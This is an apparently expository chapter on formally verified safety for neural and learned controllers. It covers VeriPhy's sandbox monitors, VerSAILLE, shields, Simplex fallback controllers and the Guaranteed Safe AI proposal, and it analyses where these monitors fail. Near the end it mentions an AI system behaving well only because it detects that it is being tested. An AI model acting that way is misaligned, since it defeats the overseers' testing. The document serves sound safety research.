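The monitors so far use real numbers. The sandbox instead stores each quantity as an interval between two 32-bit whole numbers, and a comparison can be true, false or unknown. If x lies between 1 and 2, and y between 0 and 1, then "x < x + y" is unknown because the intervals for x and x + y overlap. Bohrer and colleagues prove in Isabelle/HOL that whenever the interval version of a formula is true, the formula is true of the real numbers. The sandbox treats "unknown" like "false" and stops the robot.

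Whole numbers are precise enough because the robot measures time in milliseconds, speed in millimetres per second and distance in micrometres. The limit of 5.5 cm is then 220 × 250 = 55,000 micrometres, without any rounding.

The last two links are proved in HOL4. One shows that a CakeML program does only what the interval version of the sandbox allows. The other is the CakeML compiler's correctness theorem, which allows the compiled program to stop early if memory runs out. The robot may be moving when that happens, so the end-to-end guarantee assumes that memory doesn't run out.

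VeriPhy also has to connect the three proof assistants the chain uses. KeYmaera X exports its proofs, which have about 200,000 steps for the largest sandboxes, and a checker verified in Isabelle/HOL rechecks them. The team translated the checker's definitions to HOL4 by hand. The trusted base includes that translation and the answers to the arithmetic questions.

*HELIX* (2026) describes another route to code for control systems through verified compilation to LLVM, the low-level language that the verified interval-iteration planner also uses.

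### The robot experiments

Bohrer and colleagues tested the sandbox on a GoPiGo3, a small robot with a Raspberry Pi computer and a laser distance sensor. The robot started 75 cm from an obstacle and drove straight toward it at 10 to 25 cm/s. They tested one controller that obeyed the model and a deliberately faulty one that jumped to top speed near the obstacle. The sandbox took over about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm away.

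When the obstacle moved away, the robot followed it and stopped near its final position. When the obstacle approached, the robot stopped before reaching it. In simulations, small sensor errors caused no alarms, while large errors and maliciously moving obstacles did. These tests show that the sandbox isn't too cautious to be useful, at least for one slow robot in a simple setting.

### What VeriPhy still assumes

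The theorem treats every sensor reading as exact. The robot's sensor can be off by 3 cm, which the team allowed for with a safety margin when they set up the robot. The proof could account for this error by treating each reading as an interval. A reading of 6 cm would become 3 to 9 cm, which includes values above and below the 5.5 cm limit, so the result of the comparison would be unknown and the robot would stop.

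A larger error can pass both monitors. The sensor detects obstacles only about 94% of the time. If it misses a wall 10 cm away and reports 200 cm, the controller monitor allows full speed. The plant monitor sets only a lower limit on the distance, so it accepts the false reading.

The proof also assumes that the motors carry out each command. About 150 lines of HOL4 describe how the external functions for sensing, control and actuation should behave, and the user supplies the C code for them. Nobody has proved that the unverified controller cannot overwrite the sandbox's memory, but an operating system with seL4's isolation theorem could provide that guarantee.

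The plant monitor tests some of the physical assumptions during each run, which a proof about the model alone can't do. But it can't detect that a cycle has lasted too long until the cycle ends, and by then the robot may already have driven too far.

### VerSAILLE: a condition on the network

VeriPhy leaves the network outside the proof and checks each command as it arrives. VerSAILLE, from Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, uses the same formulas to verify the network in advance. It starts from a control envelope, an abstract controller like the one in the braking program, which says only which actions are allowed. From the envelope's proof it takes the loop invariant and the controller monitor, and requires that

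if an input satisfies the invariant, the network's output satisfies the monitor.

For the braking car, the network receives d and v and decides whether to accelerate or brake. The condition is that, for every d and v with d ≥ v²/10, the network accelerates only if d ≥ safe(v).

A network with one neuron might accelerate if d − 1.2v > 0 and otherwise brake. At 10 m/s it accelerates only beyond 12 m, which is safe. But if the car is stopped 1 cm from the obstacle, 0.01 − 0 is positive, so the network accelerates. After 0.1 s the car reaches the obstacle at 0.2 m/s. Road tests could easily miss this case.

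Changing the rule to d − 1.2v − 0.1 > 0 fixes it for a car that can't exceed 10.5 m/s. The network's threshold is then 0.1 m at a standstill, where safe(v) is 0.014 m, and 12.7 m at 10.5 m/s, where safe(v) is 12.51 m. Between these speeds, safe(v) stays below the threshold because safe(v) curves upwards and the threshold is a straight line.

### Why the guarantee has no time limit

Checking the network's outputs once is enough because the envelope's proof already covers the motion. If the car starts in a state that satisfies the invariant, the network chooses an action that the envelope allows. The envelope's proof shows that every such action leads to another state that satisfies the invariant, so the same argument applies to every later cycle.

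This is a refinement proof. Teuber and colleagues define a hybrid program that behaves exactly like the network, and show that the envelope allows everything this program does in every relevant state. The envelope's safety theorem therefore also applies to the car with the network. But the theorem treats the network as a function on real numbers, so the proof stops well short of machine code.

Most network verifiers handle only linear conditions, but safe(v) contains v². Teuber and colleagues' tool splits the inputs into regions and encloses each curve between straight lines. An ordinary verifier searches each region for violations, and a solver checks every apparent violation against the exact formula to remove false alarms caused by replacing curves with lines.

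The condition can be stricter than necessary. Suppose a network always brakes 30 m before an obstacle. From an ordinary start, the car will never be 11.2 m away at 10 m/s. If the network would accelerate in that state, the verifier still reports a violation, because the state satisfies the invariant.

### The aircraft networks

Teuber and colleagues tested VerSAILLE on networks for airborne collision avoidance. The US Federal Aviation Administration is developing ACAS X, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Researchers had trained networks with six hidden layers of 45 neurons each to give this advice. The envelope came from an existing dL proof.

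The study covered every input within set ranges for an intruder in level flight, with 6 to 40 seconds before a possible near-collision. The results depend on the most recent advice the pilot received.

| Previous advice | Result | Unsafe regions | Minutes to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | None | – |
| Do not descend | Safe | None | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 49,428 | 2 |
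| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 34,658 | 5 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5,360 | 58 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 11,323 | 22 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5,259 | 83 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 7,846 | 32 |

In one unsafe case, the pilot has been told to climb at 1,500 ft/min or more. The network then switches the advisory to a descent at that rate, and a near-collision follows six seconds later. The number of regions doesn't measure how often such cases occur in flight, since a region may be tiny or rarely encountered.

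The two safe results are also limited. They exclude the advice "clear of conflict". When the intruder was climbing or descending, a partial search found unsafe cases even after the advice "do not climb" and "do not descend".

### A brake command that speeds the car up

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) applies the method to a car on a single-lane highway. The envelope allows for a car in front that may brake at any moment. The network has one output each for braking, idling and accelerating, and the action with the largest output is chosen. Prebet and colleagues proved in KeYmaera X that a controller of this form refines the envelope.

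They then found that the simulator did not follow its written specification. In its default setting, "brake" lowers a target speed by 5 m/s. If the car is driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, braking lowers the target to 15 m/s, and the car speeds up. A car controlled by a network verified against the written specification could therefore crash in this simulator even though every step of the proof was correct.

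Prebet and colleagues trained a new network that controlled acceleration directly, but it was also unsafe. Their tool ran for 3.6 hours and found violations, including 538 that ended in a crash in the default environment.

### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis checks a network and its physical surroundings together, but only over a limited period. It starts with a set of possible states and computes a set that contains every state the system could reach after one cycle. It repeats this up to a chosen time, and the system is safe until then if none of the sets contains a crash state.

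This method needs no envelope or invariant, but the sets also contain states that the system can't reach. Suppose the braking car is going between 9 and 10 m/s and would always stop exactly 1 m short of the obstacle. It is then 9.1 m from the obstacle at 9 m/s and 11 m away at 10 m/s. A box that covers both cases also contains the state of 10 m/s at 9.1 m, from which the car would crash. Real tools use tighter shapes than boxes, but they still add some unreachable states in each cycle.

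According to Teuber and colleagues, these tools give guarantees for seconds rather than minutes or hours. That may be enough for a landing manoeuvre, but a car's cruise control has to be safe however long the trip is.

### Rounding and the size of networks

Both methods usually ignore rounding. *Toward Precision-Aware Safe Neural-Controlled Cyber–Physical Systems* notes that reachability analysis ignores the fixed-point arithmetic common in embedded computers. In *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) account for sensing, computation and actuation errors in the dL proof. They model control as a game in which one player chooses the actions and the other chooses the errors.

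In the braking example, suppose the car's true speed can be 0.1 m/s higher than the measured speed. At a measured 10 m/s, the car may be moving at 10.1 m/s and would need 11.63 m to stop instead of 11.41 m. If the envelope includes this allowance from the start, small errors further down the chain can't invalidate the proof.

Network size is a harder limit. The largest networks that Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer had verified by 2024 were the aircraft networks, with 270 neurons in total. Robustness verifiers handle far larger networks, but they check only a tiny region around one input, while VerSAILLE has to cover every state in the invariant. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes scaling as a severe problem for directly verifying large models.

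### Cameras and language models

Faster verifiers would not be enough for a network that drives from camera images. The braking condition mentions d and v, and the network in the example receives those two numbers. A network with a camera receives millions of pixel values instead. Its condition would have to say something like

if the image shows an obstacle less than safe(v) metres away, do not accelerate.

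Nobody has a formal definition of the images that show an obstacle at a given distance, in any weather and from any angle. A rendering program could generate examples, but a proof based on it would cover only images the program can produce. Zheng and colleagues make the same point about safety requirements, which concern objects and their positions rather than pixels.

Engineers can split the system into a network that estimates the distance from the image and a verified controller that uses the estimate. If the estimate is never off by more than 0.5 m, the car in the example is safe as long as, at a speed of 10 m/s, it accelerates only when the estimate is at least 11.92 m. The proof depends on the 0.5 m bound, which engineers can support only with tests. If the network misses a pedestrian, the error has no useful bound.

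Language models have the same difficulty with words. If someone tells a household robot to put a hot pan somewhere safe, a proof would need a formula defining which places in that kitchen are safe. But the model's final command may still be a number, such as an acceleration. A sandbox like VeriPhy's could check that number without any proof about the model, provided that the distance used in the check comes from a sensor with a known error bound.

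## Shields and runtime monitors around an unverified learned component

VeriPhy's sandbox protects a robot without any proof about the controller that drives it. Engineers can treat a learned component the same way by proving a theorem about a small program that limits the network's actions and leaving the network unverified. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues call such a program a shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). They compute it from a safety rule and a rough model of the environment, and it stays in place during and after training.

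### The safe set

A shield has to do more than reject actions that break the rule at once. A car heading for a cliff must brake long before it reaches the edge. The shield therefore keeps the system inside the safe set, which is the largest set of permitted states with this property: every state in it has an action whose possible successors all lie in the set too. A program can find it by repeated removal:

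```
W_0     = all permitted states
W_{k+1} = the states in W_k that have an action
          whose possible successors all lie in W_k
```

The program stops when a round removes nothing. No round removes a state that belongs to a set with the required property, so the result contains all such sets and is the largest one.

For example, a water tank might have permitted levels 1 to 4. Opening the valve for one step raises the level by 1 or 2, and closing it for one step lowers the level by 0 or 1.

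| Level | After opening | After closing | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 or 3 | 0 or 1 | Must open |
| 2 | 3 or 4 | 1 or 2 | Either |
| 3 | 4 or 5 | 2 or 3 | Must close |
| 4 | 5 or 6 | 3 or 4 | Must close |

Every level has at least one good action, so the first round removes nothing and all four levels are safe.

Suppose a more cautious model lets opening add anything from 1 to 4. At level 1, opening could now lead to 5 and closing to 0, so the first round removes level 1. Closing at level 2 could lead to level 1, so the second round removes level 2. Levels 3 and 4 drop out in the same way. The safe set is then empty, so no shield can guarantee safety under this model.

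With the original model, the guarantee holds for every learner, because the proof treats the learner's choices as demonic and each allowed action leads to another safe level. The shield with any learner attached therefore refines the specification "the level stays between 1 and 4". Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, whatever the learner does later, the model allows a violation. Their proofs cover the shield as a finite automaton, so somebody would still have to verify the program that runs it, as the VeriPhy team did for their sandbox.

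### When the real inflow is 3

Suppose the real valve sometimes adds 3. At level 1 this is harmless, because the tank only reaches 4. But at level 2 the shield allows the learner to open the valve, which can raise the level to 5 and overflow the tank. The theorem is still true, because it only covers tanks whose inflow never exceeds 2. A shield computed for inflows up to 3 would require closing the valve at level 2 and would be safe.

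The shield that Alshiekh and colleagues construct gives no protection after an observation contradicts the model, because the construction counts that observation as a win for the system and allows every action from then on. If the level jumped from 1 to 4, the shield would afterwards let the learner open the valve at level 4. This is logically consistent, because the shield has to work only in environments that fit the model, but an engineer would need to add other protection for that case.

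### Experiments, and what a shield costs

A shield can give the learner a list of allowed actions, or it can wait for the learner's choice and replace it if necessary. With replacement, the training program must either punish the rejected action or credit it with the reward that the replacement earned. Either way, the final policy may still choose forbidden actions, so the shield must stay in place after training.

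Alshiekh and colleagues also tested a shield on a larger, 100-litre tank whose valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds at up to 2 litres a second could add 6 litres. Computing the shield took less than a second. Learners found an optimal policy with or without the shield, but much sooner with it.

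In a driving simulation, the shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end. In the submarine game Seaquest, a shield enforced rules about oxygen and surfacing without changing the learner's performance. The network received only screen images, but the shield read the depth and oxygen level from the simulator's internal state, which avoids the perception problem that a real camera would raise.

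In a grid world with a moving opponent, the only learner that found the optimal path submitted a ranking of three actions to the shield at each step and received no penalty when the shield rejected an action. Shielded learners that submitted a single action or received penalties learned worse paths. Alshiekh and colleagues report that shielded learners did at least as well as unshielded ones across all the experiments.

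A shield can still reduce reward in principle, as the small tank shows. If heating is cheapest at level 4, an unshielded learner might risk opening the valve at level 3, because an inflow of 1 would bring the tank to level 4. The shield forbids this, so the learner can reach level 4 only from level 2.

### The Simplex architecture

A shield corrects single actions. In the Simplex architecture, a monitor instead transfers control to a simple, verified fallback controller when relying on the advanced one is no longer justified. The fallback only has to keep the system safe, for example by braking, hovering or aborting a landing.

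The monitor must switch while the fallback can still succeed. By the earlier braking formula, a car at 10 m/s needs 10 m to stop. At 8 m from an obstacle, it might still be able to swerve around it, so that state could be in the safe set if steering counts as an action. But if the fallback can only brake, the monitor has to take over sooner. A simpler fallback is easier to verify, but the monitor has to interrupt the advanced controller more often.

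Zheng and colleagues propose this architecture for machines that use foundation models, such as large language models and vision-language models. The foundation model may interpret a scene or suggest a plan, but it doesn't control the machine directly. In NeuroSymLand, one system they cite, a neural network converts a drone's perceptions into a symbolic description with probabilities, and the system applies safety reasoning to that description before the landing decision. Another, RusTReach, calculates which states a vehicle could reach next as it navigates. A monitor can check the results of both calculations.

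Some of the monitor's thresholds, such as how uncertain the perception system may be before the fallback takes over, come from testing. Zheng and colleagues stress that such a threshold provides evidence but not a formal guarantee. Their paper is a research agenda, so it doesn't establish how well the whole architecture would work.

### Justified speculative control

Fulton and Platzer's *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018) addresses models that turn out to be wrong. Its method, justified speculative control, starts from a controller with a safety proof in dL, such as the earlier braking program. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the method uses two monitors, much like VeriPhy's. The controller monitor restricts the learner to verified actions, and the model monitor checks whether the world still matches the model.

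While the observations fit the model, the learner looks for the most rewarding of the verified actions. If they stop fitting, it stops pursuing efficiency and tries to learn how to return to states that the model covers. Fulton and Platzer prove that learning preserves the safety guarantee, and report that a simulated cruise control kept the performance benefits of reinforcement learning. No proof covers the time spent outside the model, when the learner can only experiment.

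In the tank, the model monitor would detect a jump from 1 to 4 immediately, before anything bad had happened. If the first large inflow came at level 2, the monitor would not detect the unexpected inflow until the tank overflowed.

When Prebet and colleagues applied the method to their highway simulator, the simulator departed from the model so often that this monitor would have left the method inactive in most of the state space. They relaxed the monitor to check only whether the current state satisfied the invariant. In the tank, this would mean checking only that the level is between 1 and 4. The monitor would then miss the jump from 1 to 4, and the next one, from 2 to 5, would flood the tank.

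Fulton and Platzer's follow-up, *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), argues that one accurate model is not enough for complex surroundings, and shows how to change a model while preserving its proof. For the tank, a designer could start with one model for inflows up to 2 and another for inflows up to 3, and allow only actions that are safe in both. The valve would then stay closed at level 2 unless the designer could rule out the larger inflow.

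More recent work also tries to depend less on a model supplied in advance. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) uses proofs with adjustable parameters, and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns the model itself. A learned model can support only a statistical guarantee. If 459 independent openings never add 3, we can be 99% confident that an opening adds 3 less than 1% of the time. At a rate just below 1%, we would still expect nearly ten such inflows in a thousand further openings.

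### Shields that accept some risk

In many environments, every action carries some risk, so a shield that rules out all accidents would allow nothing. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare risks instead. Let risk(a) be the probability of an accident after action a if the agent behaves as safely as possible from then on. Their shield allows a when

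δ · risk(a) ≤ the smallest risk of any available action.

With δ = 0.5, the shield allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest one. With δ = 1 it allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it allows every action.

The shield was tested on Pac-Man, in which the agent collects dots in a maze and loses if a ghost catches it. The model of the ghosts' behavior was built from observations in small mazes. The shield's model covered only the next ten steps and left out the dots, which reduced its size for one maze from about 10^50 states to 10^12. The table gives averages over training.

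| Maze | Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Games won without | Games won with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

With three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead often isn't enough to avoid being surrounded. In a simulated warehouse, shielding a forklift at the eight crossings nearest the exit raised its success rate from 16% to 71%. Both tasks subtract 500 points for an accident, so preventing accidents raises the score directly. The higher scores therefore don't show that shielding has no downside for the rest of the task.

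Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can still make an accident likely. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that can be pictured as a journey in three stretches. The last stretch has an unavoidable 10% risk of a crash, and each of the first two offers a shortcut with its own 10% risk. Taking one shortcut makes the total risk 19%, and taking both makes it 27.1%. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows each shortcut because 19% is less than twice 10%, so an agent can take both and exceed a 20% limit for the whole journey. With twenty shortcuts, the risk would reach 89%.

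Heck and colleagues also prove that no shield can fully solve this problem. Suppose a coin flip sends an agent into one of two rooms. In each room, one action is harmless and the other always causes an accident, and the total risk must not exceed 50%. An agent may therefore choose the harmful action in one room but not in both. When an agent chooses it in room 1, the shield cannot determine what the agent would have done in room 2. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with an acceptable agent that causes accidents only in room 1. If it allows the action, it must block the harmful one in room 2, and so interferes with an acceptable agent that causes accidents only there.

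When the limit is zero, a shield can ensure safety without interfering with any acceptable agent, as Alshiekh and colleagues' shield does. A positive limit, like the earlier requirements on averages and secrets, applies to all possible runs taken together, but a shield observes only one run.

Heck and colleagues therefore offer compromises. A pessimistic shield is based on the worst case for the runs that did not happen. It keeps the total risk within the limit, but in their experiments it allowed no more than a shield that permits no avoidable risk. An optimistic shield is based on the best case and blocks only a few clearly dangerous actions, but it cannot guarantee that the risk stays within the limit. They also build safe shields gradually from records of an agent's past choices, and these allow considerably more. The program must wait until the end of an episode to update such a shield,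 because updating after every step can push the risk over the limit even if each version is safe by itself.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) handles noisy sensors by adjusting the agent's action probabilities instead of rejecting actions. Suppose the agent would accelerate or brake with equal probability, and the sensor readings make accelerating safe with probability 0.6 and braking certainly safe. The shield multiplies each action's probability by the probability that it is safe, then rescales the results to 0.375 for accelerating and 0.625 for braking. This makes the agent safer, but it still accelerates more than a third of the time.

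### Contracts between components

A system proof has to combine what engineers know about the sensor, the shield, the learner and the tank. An assume-guarantee contract (A, G) pairs an assumption A with a guarantee G, and a component meets the contract if G holds in every run in which A holds.

To combine two contracts, first rewrite each guarantee as "if A then G", which doesn't change which components meet it. The combined contract is then

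```
G = G1 and G2
A = (A1 and A2) or not G
```

The words "or not G" remove assumptions that one component already guarantees to the other. Suppose a sensor gives the right level if the water is clean, and the shield sends an allowed command if the reading is right. The combined assumption should be only that the water is clean. This is enough to satisfy the formula, because when the water is clean, either the reading is right and both assumptions hold, or the reading is wrong and the sensor has broken its guarantee, so "not G" holds.

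The tank and the shield depend on each other. The shield can find an allowed command only if the current level is safe, and the next level is safe only if the shield sends an allowed command. Induction over time resolves this circularity. The first level is safe, so the first command is allowed, so the second level is safe, and so on.

Without a shield, the system proof would need a strong contract requiring the learner to open the valve at level 1 and close it at levels 3 and 4 whenever the reading is right. VerSAILLE has to prove such a condition about a network. With a shield, the learner needs to guarantee almost nothing, because the shield sends an allowed command whenever the learner's is forbidden, meaningless or late. The proof still assumes that the learner cannot overwrite the shield's memory or reach the valve directly. An isolation theorem like seL4's can help justify this assumption.

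Zheng and colleagues recommend contracts for learned perception too. Such a contract might specify that, assuming daylight and a working camera, distance estimates are accurate to within 0.5 m. Engineers expect this to hold, but nobody has proved it. Zheng and colleagues want the component to report "unknown" when the contract's assumptions fail, so that the fallback can take over.

### Guaranteed safe AI

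*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) extends this scheme to AI systems in general. The proposal has three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a guarantee that anyone can check. For the tank, the world model gives the possible inflows and outflows, the specification is "between 1 and 4", and the removal procedure is the verifier.

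The guarantee can be a proof for all inputs or an upper limit on the probability of harm. If neither is available, Dalrymple and colleagues accept an estimate of that limit, provided it converges with more computing time. They want society to decide how much risk the specification may allow.

They argue that testing cannot provide enough confidence for powerful systems, because testers can miss failures and a system might behave well only because it detects that it is being tested. They compare AI with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but better theory later reduced the rate to under 0.4% per decade. Their self-driving car example understates the problem. They suggest that a car that drives a million miles without intervention probably fails less than once per million miles, but a car that averages exactly one failure per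 million miles would have a 37% chance of passing that test.

The proposal is still a research programme. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities from a conference with over 100 participants, includes specification and verification among the areas that need work. It distinguishes verification, checking whether a system meets its specification, from validation, checking whether the specification meets people's needs. Zheng and colleagues wrote in 2026 that full verification of general-purpose models is still technically remote, and that many open-ended tasks are hard even to specify.

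Critics such as Andrew Dickson object that nobody can obtain the necessary models and specifications for open-ended settings. To prove that an AI system's answers to questions from the public are harmless, somebody would need a model of what readers do with them. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to cover all relevant effects, and to err on the side of including too many. But if the model includes every reaction that nobody can rule out, almost any answer might lead to harm, and the verifier would approve none. The same thing happened to the tank when the model allowed inflows up to 4.

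Dalrymple and colleagues concede that harm and causation are hard to define formally. They reply that engineers can sometimes define harm for one use, and can work with several specifications or world models at once, weighted by probability. This helps if at least one of the models is roughly right. If every model of the tank has an inflow of at most 2, no weighting will predict an inflow of 3.

More modestly, Zheng and colleagues propose applying proofs only where people can state what is correct, and limiting the AI system's authority everywhere else. AI agents that write proofs reduce the verifier's work, but people still have to judge whether the model and the specification are right.

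How much the model has to cover depends on what the AI system can do. If its only outputs are "open" and "close", the tank's model and shield are enough, however capable the system is. If the system can also send messages to the operator, the model has to include what the operator might do after reading them.
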